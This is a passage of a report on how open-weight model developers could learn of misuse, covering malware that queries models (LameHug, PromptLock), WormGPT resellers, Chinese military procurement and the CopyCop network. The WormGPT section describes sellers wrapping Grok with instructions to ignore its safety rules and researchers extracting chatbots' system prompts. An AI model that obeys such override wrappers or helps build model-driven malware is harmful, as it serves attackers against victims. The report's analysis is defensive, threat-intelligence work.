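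The version checks that can raise download counts reveal more about which model somebody uses. Each request has to specify the model's repository, so Hugging Face can see which model the program is loading. A developer that pays for the hub's request logs may see the checks too. They are probably the closest thing to telemetry that an open-weight developer can get, though users can turn them off with one setting.

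Ollama and LM Studio learn less about what happens after a download. According to its documentation, Ollama doesn't see prompts when people run models locally. It does deliver the models people download from its own library, and these downloads may not appear in the developer's Hugging Face figures. LM Studio uses anonymised records of searches and downloads to measure which models are popular. Its policy lists when it shares information, and the list doesn't include reporting to model developers.

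None of these companies has to give the model's developer anything. The vLLM project publishes some combined statistics, but Meta would have to ask for anything more detailed, and the project couldn't provide prompts because it never collected them.

### Machines with no connection

LM Studio loses few functions without an internet connection. According to its *Offline Operation*, people can still chat with a model, ask it about documents and run a local server.

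vLLM can work offline too. If telemetry is still on, the program tries to contact vLLM's server, ignores the failure and continues. It also saves each report in a file on the computer's own disk, where only somebody with access to that machine can read it.

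## Malware and criminal forums

Security companies and government agencies can discover criminal use of a model even when the model runs on a private machine. They gather evidence about attackers from malware (malicious software), criminal forums, servers and the attacks themselves. This evidence, called threat intelligence, sometimes includes the model's name.

Criminal material, such as a phishing email, usually doesn't show which model was used to make it. The clearest evidence comes from malware that calls a language model while it runs, because the program has to contain an address for its requests and usually the name of the model it uses. Malware that a model only helped to write doesn't need to contain either.

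### LameHug

On 10 July 2025, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, learned of suspicious emails to government bodies. The senders used hijacked email accounts and posed as ministry officials. According to Security Affairs' *LameHug*, the emails carried malware that used a language model to turn written descriptions of tasks into computer commands. The model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model designed for programming, which the malware reached through Hugging Face's hosted service.

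Investigators could find the model, its host and the prompts in a single file of the malware. The makers had disguised some copies as an image generator, and Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* reproduces the main script of one of them, including the call to Hugging Face. Google, which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, reported that it used the prompts to request commands for collecting information about the computer and copying documents.

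The malware sent its requests to Hugging Face, not Alibaba. Hugging Face could have logged them, along with any account whose access key the malware used. But the malware ran on the victims' computers, so most of the network addresses in such a log would have belonged to the victims. Hugging Face could also have closed the account, which Alibaba could only have asked it to do.

The attackers' identity is less certain than the model's. CERT-UA's alert of 17 July, *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), linked the malware to APT28, a Russian state hacking group, with "moderate" confidence. It gave no reasons, as Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) points out.

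Later accounts attribute LameHug to APT28 without the earlier caution. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, lists it as software that APT28 has used against targets in Ukraine. Google also names APT28, and describes the case as the first time it saw malware query a language model in a live operation. Google may well have had its own evidence, since it dates its discovery to June, a month before the Ukrainian alert. However, Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) credits Ukraine with finding the malware first.

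### PromptLock

In August 2025, the Slovak security company ESET found a program that used an OpenAI model to produce ransomware, which locks a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment. ESET identified the model correctly but did not know who had written the program or why.

The files came from VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus programs to check. Security companies can search these uploads. ESET told The Hacker News (2025) that someone in the United States had uploaded the files on 25 August. Two days after the upload, ESET (2025) announced in a press release that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock.

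As with LameHug, the evidence was in the code. The program contained plain-English prompts and requested "gpt-oss:20b", Ollama's name for gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released earlier the same month. The program did not contain the model's weights. ESET explained that an attacker could forward the requests to a separate server running Ollama, which might be the attacker's own or, in principle, a stranger's exposed server. The requests would not have reached OpenAI in either case.

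The model name is also slightly weaker evidence here than it was for LameHug. Hugging Face controls which model runs under a given name on its own service, but the owner of an Ollama server can give any model any name. The code therefore shows which model the author meant to use but can't prove which one ran.

PromptLock turned out to be the work of researchers at New York University (NYU). *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory prototype they built to test whether language models could run a ransomware attack without human help. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing without marking it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

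Accounts differ on how badly ESET misjudged the files. iTnews writes that ESET took them for working ransomware from criminals, and Raz blamed the alarm on a mistaken belief that the prototype was already in circulation. But ESET had called PromptLock a proof of concept in its press release of 27 August. Its mistake was mostly one of emphasis, since few readers of a headline about the first AI-powered ransomware would have imagined a university experiment.

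ESET corrected its announcement on 3 September with a note saying that the NYU prototype "closely resembles" the files it had found, but it maintained that the files were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says ESET learned the truth two days after its announcement. If so, the correction took several more days to appear.

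The correction left OpenAI with evidence that gpt-oss-20b could be used to build ransomware, but not that criminals had been doing so within weeks of its release, as had first appeared. There was no attacker and no victim. OpenAI could not have determined this from the files, because a criminal's version could have contained the same prompts and model name.

The researchers' reasons for using open-weight models may also apply to real attackers. Raz and colleagues explain that cloud providers block requests related to ransomware and may revoke the customer's key or suspend the account. An attacker who runs the model privately to avoid this does not appear in hosting services' logs and does not have to upload anything to VirusTotal.

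Some attackers do upload their own malware, though. According to Axios, Google watched the developer of another malware program, PromptFlux, submit new versions to VirusTotal, probably to test whether antivirus programs would catch them.

### Searching for keys and prompts

Researchers can also search VirusTotal systematically for malware that uses language models. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, describes two ways SentinelLABS did this.

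SentinelLABS used two methods. It first looked for API keys. Each company's keys follow a recognisable pattern, and OpenAI's contain a fixed identifier, so a simple rule can flag files with matching text. A year-long search found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. SentinelLABS also looked for text that resembled instructions to a language model, then used a small language model to pick out instructions that seemed malicious.

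Most of the 7,000 files were harmless leaks, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. A programmer would produce such a file by forgetting to remove a key before sharing a program.

MalTerminal may be the earliest known malware to use a language model, in this case OpenAI's closed model GPT-4. Nobody has shown that it was used in an attack. A September 2025 report in The Hacker News says it could be a proof of concept or a tool for authorised security tests, but eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory* treats it as a sign that attackers are already experimenting "in real-world contexts".

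The search for keys works only for malware that uses a service with accounts. Malware runs on a victim's computer, where its author can't type in a password, so the key normally has to be included in the program. The provider can also stop the malware by revoking the key.

A self-hosted model usually needs no API key. With Ollama, for example, malware needs only the server's address and the model's name. Delamotte says in *LLM Malware In the Wild* that the SentinelLABS rule looked for OpenAI and Anthropic keys. That rule would miss PromptLock and any other program that calls a private server. There would also be no key to revoke. The search for prompts could still find PromptLock, because its prompts were in the file.

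If researchers counted models by their keys alone, they would therefore find almost nothing but commercial services, however many attackers ran their own models.

Developers can search malware samples themselves. Google's researchers found PromptFlux by scanning VirusTotal for code that called Gemini, the company's closed model. An open-weight developer has no single endpoint to search for, but it could search for its models' names. "Qwen2.5-Coder" would have matched the LameHug script, and "gpt-oss" would have matched PromptLock.

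Such a search would also return a lot of legitimate software, which somebody would have to sort from the malware. It would miss malware whose author had renamed the model or disguised the text. Google reports that newer versions of LameHug already include obfuscation, which makes code harder to read. But the method is cheap, and it is one of the few ways an open-weight developer could find misuse without waiting for somebody else to report it.

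### The models sold as WormGPT

Criminals also sell access to chatbots that they advertise as having no restrictions. The best known, WormGPT, launched on a hacking forum in June 2023 and typically cost €60 to €100 a month. It used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. WormGPT closed that August, on the day the journalist Brian Krebs named its creator, but other sellers adopted the brand.

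Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, investigated two of these successors for the security company Cato Networks. Their sellers, who called themselves keanu and xzin0vich, had advertised them on another criminal forum and provided access through Telegram. Simonovich's team questioned both chatbots and got them to reveal their system prompts.

The keanu version said it ran on xAI's model Grok. Simonovich concluded that the seller was passing customers' messages to xAI's endpoint, with added instructions to ignore Grok's safety rules. The xzin0vich version's system prompt told it not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model". Mixtral is an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The chatbot also gave technical details that matched Mixtral's design, such as the number of "experts" (parts of the network) that process each token. Simonovich was highly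 confident that it was Mixtral.

The system prompt is better evidence than the technical details, because the seller had little reason to mention Mixtral in it unless the chatbot used Mixtral. A language model cannot look up its own design, and Mixtral's design is public, so a different model with "Mixtral" in its instructions might have repeated the same figures from its training data.

xAI could search its logs for the leaked system prompt, find the seller's account and close it. Mistral could do the same only if the seller was using Mistral's own service, and Simonovich's evidence does not show where the model was running.

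It also reveals little about the buyers. The xzin0vich Telegram channel had about 7,500 members, but some may never have paid for the chatbot or asked it for anything illegal.

### What criminals say about running their own models

On forums, people discuss which models they have tried and what they think of them. *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), by the security company research team Check Point Research, found people of every skill level exploring self-hosted models to avoid content filters and account bans and to keep their activities private.

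Some named the models they had installed, including the uncensored derivatives wizardlm-33b-v1.0-uncensored and openhermes-2.5-mistral. Mistral could recognise one of its own models from the second name, but the first doesn't identify the original model's developer.

Many forum users complained that local models made things up, and estimated that a good set-up would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take 3 to 12 months to train. They discussed fine-tuning but had done little of it. One seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive". Most still preferred commercial models and exchanged advice about which providers were least strict. A few people who ran local models offered to produce forbidden material for others, so one private copy may serve several criminals.

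Check Point also cites test results from RAPTOR, a legitimate tool for security research. Its developers found that leading commercial models reliably wrote working code for exploiting software flaws, while code from models they ran through Ollama was "often broken".

These findings are good evidence of what forum users thought in early 2026, but weaker evidence of what open-weight models could do at the time. The two derivatives that Check Point names date from 2023, and someone who had tried only those would have had a poor impression of the models available three years later.

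Forum users are also not typical of all attackers. Check Point acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from relatively unsophisticated attackers and that more capable ones leave far fewer traces on open forums.

Check Point's own best example is VoidLink, a sophisticated piece of malware that it exposed in January 2026. Check Point first assumed from the quality of the code that a team had spent months on it. It then found development files that the author had accidentally left exposed. The files showed that one person had produced more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week with TRAE SOLO, a commercial programming tool from the Chinese company ByteDance. The finished malware had shown no sign of AI use. If the author had used a self-hosted model and protected the files, the model's developer would have had nothing to find.

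### The warnings of late 2026

By November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, by three of its staff, discusses agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that let a language model operate hacking tools by itself. Security professionals originally designed them for authorised tests.

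Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC said attacks had become cheaper largely because these frameworks were widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers can give attackers access to closed models. The statement doesn't include how many attackers used each route, so it can't establish that open-weight models caused most of the rise.

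Martin names six frameworks but no models. One of the frameworks, Artex, was getting the most attention. The models are probably missing because the evidence comes from victims' logs. These logs contain the requests that a framework sends to the victim's systems, and the NCSC says the current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. The framework's exchanges with the model pass between the attacker's computer and whatever machine runs the model, so the victim's logs don't contain them. If one attacker used Artex with Qwen and another used it with GLM, their victims might see no difference.

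The NCSC may know more than it publishes. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* explains that formal NCSC assessments combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. Outsiders, including the models' developers, cannot examine the classified intelligence.

The NCSC's warning doesn't necessarily contradict Check Point's findings. Check Point studied what people wrote on forums in January and February, while the NCSC drew on incidents that organisations reported in the autumn. Open-weight models had improved in between, and ready-made frameworks spare attackers much of the work that forum users had found tiresome. The change may also have been sudden. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software companies were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable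 rise in attacks.

TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, went further than the NCSC by linking attacks to a particular developer. According to Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (25 August 2026), TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. The firm said DeepSeek's models were popular with Chinese hackers because the models perform well and are easy to customise.

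But TeamT5 said it could not always identify the model. Its statement about DeepSeek therefore describes a general preference, and DeepSeek could not use it to count the attacks that involved its models. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, since the groups may have hired more people or received new orders in the same period.

The preference for DeepSeek also doesn't show where the models were running. Hackers who customise a model have probably downloaded it, but the hacker in Zhuhai whom Unit 42 investigated used DeepSeek's own endpoint.

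### Why the known cases are not typical

Most of these identifications depended on something an attacker could have hidden. LameHug's authors left the model's name in readable code, VoidLink's author exposed his files, and the WormGPT sellers let strangers question their chatbots. Attackers who avoid such mistakes are missing from the evidence, and they may choose different models.

Suppose 100 malware authors use commercial services and 100 run their own models. If investigators identify the model in 20 per cent of the first group's malware and 2 per cent of the second's, they will publish 20 cases involving commercial services and 2 involving privately run models. Commercial services would then account for 91 per cent of the known cases but only half of the real ones. Nobody knows the true detection rates, so nobody can correct the published figures for this.

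Security companies also have products to sell, and reporting a new threat brings them publicity. About a year after ESET discovered PromptLock, Dongaonkar analysed it for the security company SonicWall in *AI Meets Ransomware*. He presented it as ransomware, did not mention NYU, and ended by listing the SonicWall products that detect it. A developer relying on this article would think the case, settled in September 2025, was still open. Simonovich's article also recommends several of Cato's products.

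The companies' commercial interest doesn't make their technical findings wrong. ESET published codes that identify seven PromptLock files, so competitors could find the same files and check its analysis. Check Point had a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of self-hosted models, but reported that criminals found them disappointing. Commercial interest is more likely to affect which cases companies publicise and how they describe them than factual findings such as whether a file contains a model's name.

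Finally, developers learn about many cases late. The gap between the first known trace of a case and its publication varies enormously:

| Case | First known trace | Public report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptLock | Upload on 25 August 2025 | 27 August 2025, corrected on 3 September | 2 days |
| LameHug | Reports of emails on 10 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 7 days |
| WormGPT on Grok | Advertisement on 25 February 2025 | 17 June 2025 | 16 weeks |
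| WormGPT on Mixtral | Advertisement on 26 October 2024 | 17 June 2025 | Nearly 8 months |
| MalTerminal | Probably before November 2023 | September 2025 | At least 22 months |

The gaps for LameHug and PromptLock are short partly because they start when somebody reported the emails or uploaded the files. Google's account suggests that the attackers had been using LameHug for weeks before that.

eSecurity Planet dates MalTerminal from the OpenAI endpoint that it called, which OpenAI has since deprecated, meaning that it no longer recommends or supports it. A closed provider can eventually switch off an old endpoint and disable any malware that still depends on it, even malware it has never heard of. OpenAI cannot do this to a program that calls gpt-oss-20b on a private server.

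## ChatBIT and other military uses found in public records

Armed forces keep many of their tools secret, but their researchers publish papers and file patents, and their buyers advertise for suppliers. Studying this material is called open-source intelligence, a term unrelated to open-source software. Analysts have used it to find Chinese military researchers working with several open-weight models. The best-known case is ChatBIT, a question-answering tool built on an early version of Meta's Llama.

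### How ChatBIT came to light

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Meta releases the first Llama models, including one with 13 billion weights |
| June 2024 | Chinese researchers publish a paper on ChatBIT |
| 1 November 2024 | The Jamestown Foundation and Reuters report on the paper, and Meta calls any such use unauthorised |
| By 5 November 2024 | Meta allows US military contractors to use Llama |
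| 13 December 2024 | An institute involved in ChatBIT files a patent application that mentions Llama |

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) appeared in the Chinese journal *National Defense Technology*. Three of its six authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University. The other two worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA).

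The paper got little attention abroad until 1 November, when *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) discussed it along with other Chinese work on Llama. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, published Cheung's article. Reuters reported on the paper the same day in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), which quoted Cheung. This was about 20 months after Meta released the model and more than four months after the paper came out. The researchers had started using Llama earlier than that, since they had to finish the work before publishing it.

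The paper was public, and its English abstract names both ChatBIT and LLaMA-13B. Meta could have found it in the summer by searching an index of Chinese journals for its model's name.

Meta's director of public policy told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". In another reply, quoted by Fortune (2024), Meta called the role of "a single, and outdated" version of an American model irrelevant, given how much China is investing in AI. Neither reply suggests that Meta had noticed ChatBIT on its own.

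### What the paper shows

Zhang and colleagues wanted a model that could answer questions about military matters using public information. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records online, fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on them to create ChatBIT, and compared it with Vicuna-13B, a Llama derivative made for general conversation. ChatBIT scored higher on all four measures, by 1.6 to 3.2 points.

These measures, BLEU and three versions of ROUGE, count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer, usually on a scale of 0 to 100. A wrong answer that uses the expected vocabulary can therefore score higher than a correct answer in different words. A model trained on military dialogues should do better on such a test than one that was not. The result is believable, but it only weakly supports the abstract's claim that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information.

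The press made the result sound more impressive. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT beat some models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4. The abstract mentions only Vicuna-13B, and according to Cheung, the 90 per cent figure is a claim about Vicuna's general performance. A lead of two or three points over Vicuna on military vocabulary doesn't show that ChatBIT is nearly as capable as GPT-4.

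Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, by contrast understated the importance of the 100,000 records when she called them "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens that most models train on. The researchers fine-tuned a model for which Meta had already done the expensive initial training, and fine-tuning on a fairly small set of examples can change a model's behaviour considerably. This is much of the appeal of open weights for militaries and other users.

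It is also unclear which Llama the researchers used. Reuters called it Llama 2 13B but dated it to February 2023, when only the first Llama existed. Cheung also connects it with Llama 2. The researchers most likely used the first Llama, because the abstract uses its name, "LLaMA-13B". The version matters to Meta because the first Llama was licensed for research and non-commercial use, while Llama 2 had a different licence.

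The paper is good evidence that the researchers ran an experiment, since they had no obvious reason to invent one and gave their names, employers, method and results. It is not evidence that any military unit used ChatBIT. According to Reuters, the researchers wrote that they would explore uses such as strategic planning and command decisions "in the future", and didn't say whether ChatBIT had entered service. Cheung reports that Academy researchers considered ChatBIT ready for deployment, but they were judging their own work.

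Cheung found several other projects by reading Chinese journals and conference papers. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second program made the moment-to-moment adjustments. In a simulation, this raised the score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers at an institute of the arms maker Norinco studied how Llama 2 could control simulated troops in training exercises.

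The AVIC paper was dated October 2024, so Cheung found it within about a month. The delay can be much shorter than it was for ChatBIT when someone is already searching the right journals for a particular model.

The papers show that people at several military and defence institutes thought Llama was worth trying, and that some of them got encouraging results in tests they designed themselves. The papers don't establish Cheung's conclusion that such work is "improving the country's national defense capabilities".

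### From Llama to DeepSeek

In 2025, analysts also began to find mentions of DeepSeek's models in PLA tenders, which are public requests for companies to supply something and sometimes specify an AI model. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, found the first tenders mentioning DeepSeek in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1. By late May there were more than 150 references in procurement documents from the PLA and China's defence industry, though some were repeat references to the same document.

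Two more counts came out in October 2025. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found "dozens" of documents from the previous six months that explicitly called for tools using DeepSeek's models. *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Baptista and Potkin, 2025), a Reuters report, drew on hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year that referred to DeepSeek and only one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen.

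These figures are compatible, because one counts references and the others count documents that different people happened to see. They are also small compared with the number of notices on the PLA's platform, which Cheung and Lau put at around 25,000 a day, or about 4.5 million in six months. If 60 of those notices called for DeepSeek, that would be 1 in 75,000.

Tenders can be much more specific about purpose than download counts or scans. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, gave several examples in April 2026. Both work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which collects Chinese military procurement documents. Their examples include:

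- a unit in Anhui Province that wanted a training ground for cyber operations, connected to DeepSeek "and other large models", with functions such as "intelligent attack" (March 2025)
- a PLA laboratory that wanted 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors for research using "DeepSeek-70B" and "Qwen-32B" (May 2025)
- a unit that wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, drafting documents, and analysing flight paths and images (August 2025)

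DeepSeek and Alibaba could learn from the laboratory's request who wanted to use their models, for what kind of work and on what hardware. The companies' logs would contain none of this information if the laboratory ran the models on its own processors.

The request may also concern Meta, since "DeepSeek-70B" is probably one of the R1 models that DeepSeek built on Llama. DeepSeek built others on Alibaba's Qwen. A search of tenders for "Llama" or "Qwen" would miss these models, so Reuters' ratio of twelve to one may exaggerate DeepSeek's lead over Alibaba.

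Patent applications show that Chinese military researchers did not abandon Llama after Meta's public objection. In December 2024, a centre at the Academy of Military Science applied for a patent on a way of turning English-language websites into short Chinese news reports. Haver lists Geng Guotong, a ChatBIT co-author who worked at the centre, first among the inventors. The application mentions Llama, Qwen and several other models. Two months earlier, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology had filed a patent application on processing satellite images that repeatedly refers to Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B.

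However, a model's name in a patent application doesn't prove that the inventors used it. Another Academy institute filed an application in September 2024 on summarising intelligence. It mentions Llama, GPT-4, Claude, Gopher and Chinchilla. Google DeepMind never released the last two to the public, so the institute almost certainly couldn't have run them. At least some of the models must therefore be mentioned only as background, and Llama may be one of them.

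### Ranking the records

The most useful kind of record depends on the question. A research paper is the best evidence that somebody tried a model, while a contract is better evidence that the military wants to use it.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User's own statement | The speaker's organisation uses the model | How much, and whether it helps |
| Research paper | Named people ran an experiment with a named model | Whether anyone used the result outside the experiment |
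| Contract award | A military buyer chose a supplier | Whether the supplier delivered a working system |
| Tender | A military unit wanted a tool of this kind | Whether anyone built it |
| Patent application | An institute designed a method and wanted to protect it | Whether it built the system or ran the models it mentions |
| Supplier's claim | The company wants buyers to believe it sells such a tool | Whether the tool exists and works as described |
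| Rival government's accusation | The government's public position | The facts, unless it also publishes evidence |

Only one of the records here, a user's statement, directly describes use. Cheung and Lau report that a senior official at AVIC's Shenyang aircraft design institute, who helped develop two Chinese fighter jets, said his team was using DeepSeek. He also praised its potential for aeronautical research. His statement is fairly strong evidence of use at a defence company, but not of DeepSeek flying a plane or choosing a target.

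TRS, a Chinese software company, said in its 2024 annual report that customers for its DeepSeek-based intelligence model included two PLA universities. Haver relies partly on this claim in judging that the PLA is "likely" using DeepSeek for intelligence work. An annual report is a better source than an advertisement, because a company can be penalized for misleading its shareholders. But TRS had an interest in appearing successful, and the universities have not confirmed the claim.

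The table row with the weakest evidence matters a great deal to DeepSeek. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that the company "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not reply to Reuters' questions. The tenders do not settle whether this is true, because the weights are public and a contractor can build a military system on R1 without DeepSeek's help or knowledge.

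### A surveillance tool that OpenAI noticed

OpenAI discovered another apparent use of Llama by accident, because the people involved also used ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. Some of the users wrote sales pitches for a tool that would monitor social media, including X, Facebook and Telegram, for posts on Chinese politics and calls to join human rights protests. The pitches claimed that the tool's findings went to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in countries such as the United States and Germany, but OpenAI could not verify this.

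One of the accounts asked ChatGPT to correct code that seemed to belong to the tool. The model that appeared most often in the code was "llama3.1:8b", Ollama's name for a Llama model with eight billion weights. OpenAI saw no sign that the tool ran on OpenAI models. It also couldn't see "whether, how, or where" anyone had installed the tool.

The case became public within seven months of Meta's release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Meta's own records would not have revealed it, because the prompts and answers would have stayed on the tool's server. OpenAI, a competitor of Meta, could see the code only because a programmer pasted it into OpenAI's closed service.

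The case first appeared in a longer OpenAI report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), whose introduction refers to models from OpenAI "and another U.S. AI lab". OpenAI wrote that assessing the impact would require information from others, including whoever operated the open-weight models. Those operators were probably the people building the surveillance tool, who were unlikely to help.

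This kind of discovery may become rarer because open-weight models can now do much of the programming work that these users needed ChatGPT for. If the programmer had used a local copy of Qwen to correct the code, neither OpenAI nor Meta would have seen it.

### Announced use by the United States and its allies

Open-weight models are also put to military use outside China, and in the United States some of this use is official policy. Llama's terms prohibited military use in general, but within days of the ChatBIT reports, Meta was allowing US military contractors to use the model. Fortune remarked that this was much like what the Chinese researchers had done without permission. Meta also made exceptions for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. RSIS, a research school in Singapore, notes that the US Department of Defense has explored similar applications with American technology companies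 (RSIS, 2025).

Under an exception of this kind, Meta knows which governments and contractors may use Llama but not what they do with it. A contractor that installs Llama on a classified network has good reason to keep its prompts from Meta, even if it has permission to use the model.

Chinese military researchers study American public records much as Cheung and CSET study Chinese ones. Haver describes a May 2024 article in which a researcher at the Academy of Military Science discussed US military uses of generative AI. The article reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, started a programme in May 2023 to use generative AI for open-source intelligence. Zhang and colleagues built ChatBIT for the same task. The Chinese researcher faced the same difficulty as Western analysts, since a published programme description doesn't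 show how well the tool worked or who used it.

The public may not know which model a well-known military system uses. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) compares Chinese plans with the Maven Smart System in the United States, Lavender and Gospel in Israel, and Delta in Ukraine. It describes all four as tools that support military decisions but does not identify which models, if any, they use. An open-weight developer could not tell from this description whether its own model was involved.

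The evidence can't show which country's military uses open-weight models more. The American examples come mostly from announcements, while the Chinese ones come from analysts who searched thousands of documents for them. A similar search of British or Israeli tenders might find projects that nobody has yet connected with a particular model.

### Secrecy, translation and exaggeration

Probasco and colleagues carried out the largest of these searches, covering more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. All the requests were unclassified, and none was for a major weapons system. Most had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. The researchers state that they can't tell from the requests whether suppliers produced anything that worked or that the PLA adopted. The PLA's most important projects are probably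 the least likely to appear in such a collection.

They used keywords and an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to pick out the AI-related requests. They translated these with a language model and checked a large subset by hand against the Chinese originals. Some terms remain ambiguous even in a good translation. The Chinese phrase for "target detection" can refer to choosing something to attack, but it is also the ordinary term for software that finds objects in a picture. "Large model" can mean a language model or another kind of AI, so Haver counted it as generative AI only when other information confirmed this.

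Technical terms can be misread too. Haver found a shipbuilding research institute that wanted a tool with an "OpenAI interface" and concluded that it was probably seeking OpenAI's technology. That may be right, but programmers often use the term for any program that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, as vLLM and many other programs for running open-weight models do. The institute may instead have wanted to run Qwen or DeepSeek on its own servers.

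People also make mistakes when they summarise technical papers. Cheung and Lau report that experts at a PLA academy considered R1 too large for small drones and preferred "the more compact V3". But DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and the two have the same number of weights, so either the experts or the summary must be wrong. A developer that took the passage literally would get a false idea of which model the PLA might put on a drone.

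Researchers and suppliers both have reasons to exaggerate. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for a team of human planners. To finish in 48 hours, the planners would have to assess a scenario about every 17 seconds without a break. Reuters reported the claim but could not verify it.

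Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company with 266 employees, won one of the PLA's biggest contracts for DeepSeek-based tools, according to Cheung and Lau. In February 2026, the PLA banned it from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified documents in a bid. Sun (2026), in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, argues that the number of contracts is therefore a poor measure of what the PLA can do. The penalty is a good reason not to count a contract award as a working system, though it doesn't show that the company's DeepSeek tools were fake.

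Analysts can also overstate the evidence. Cheung told Reuters that he had examined several hundred PLA tenders and that dozens of them called for DeepSeek. Sun describes these in an article as "hundreds of DeepSeek-specific procurement tenders".

Readers often can't check such claims against the originals. Probasco and colleagues write that the requests they studied are no longer online, and they leave out references to individual documents because the material is sensitive. Recorded Future also doesn't share the procurement documents it used. Meta or DeepSeek could ask either group for copies, but would have to know that a relevant document existed.

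Access to other sources is shrinking too. According to Sun, Beijing has restricted foreign access to company registers, court records and academic databases, and may do the same with military procurement data. If foreign readers had been unable to see the academic article on ChatBIT in 2024, Meta might never have heard of the model.

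## CopyCop and the tracing of content to one model

People often publish the text and images they generate with a model. If a developer could recognise its own model's output, it could learn about the model's use on private machines without help from whoever runs them. The best-documented attempt to trace published content to a model concerns CopyCop, a Russian-linked network of fake news websites that probably uses a version of Meta's Llama 3.

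### How Recorded Future identified the model

Recorded Future found CopyCop in March 2024. The company's report, *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), describes sites that used AI to copy articles from real news outlets and give them a political slant. The sites published more than 19,000 articles a month, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*.

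The claim about Llama comes from Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), which counted over 300 new sites that year. It concludes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from Russian military intelligence (the GRU) and a Moscow think tank.

Recorded Future wrote that CopyCop "almost certainly" uses language models to rewrite articles, that these are "very likely" self-hosted and uncensored, and that the model is "likely" a version of Llama 3. Under the US intelligence standard the company follows, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95 per cent, "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent, and "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent.

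| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies left in published articles | A language model rewrote these articles | Which model, since many chatbots write similar replies |
| A reply giving January 2023 as the end of the model's knowledge | A model trained on data up to about that date | The exact model, because models often get this date wrong |
| Dougan's remarks at a Moscow roundtable in January 2025 | He was interested in an "uncensored" Llama model | Which version he used, and for which articles |
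| A login page for Open WebUI, a chat program, on a site linked to Dougan | Somebody had probably set up a self-hosted model | Which model was behind the page |
| A script visible in a French television interview with Dougan | He ran models with Ollama | Which of Ollama's many models he used |
| Earlier findings by the Washington Post and the US Treasury | The GRU helped pay for the servers | Which model wrote a particular article |

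The script contained a function called "restart_ollama", which is good evidence of self-hosting because a customer of a commercial service has no server to restart. Dougan also said in the interview that he did not rely on commercial services. The evidence that the model was Llama is weaker, consisting mainly of his own remarks and the Washington Post's reporting, with some support from the date in the leaked reply.

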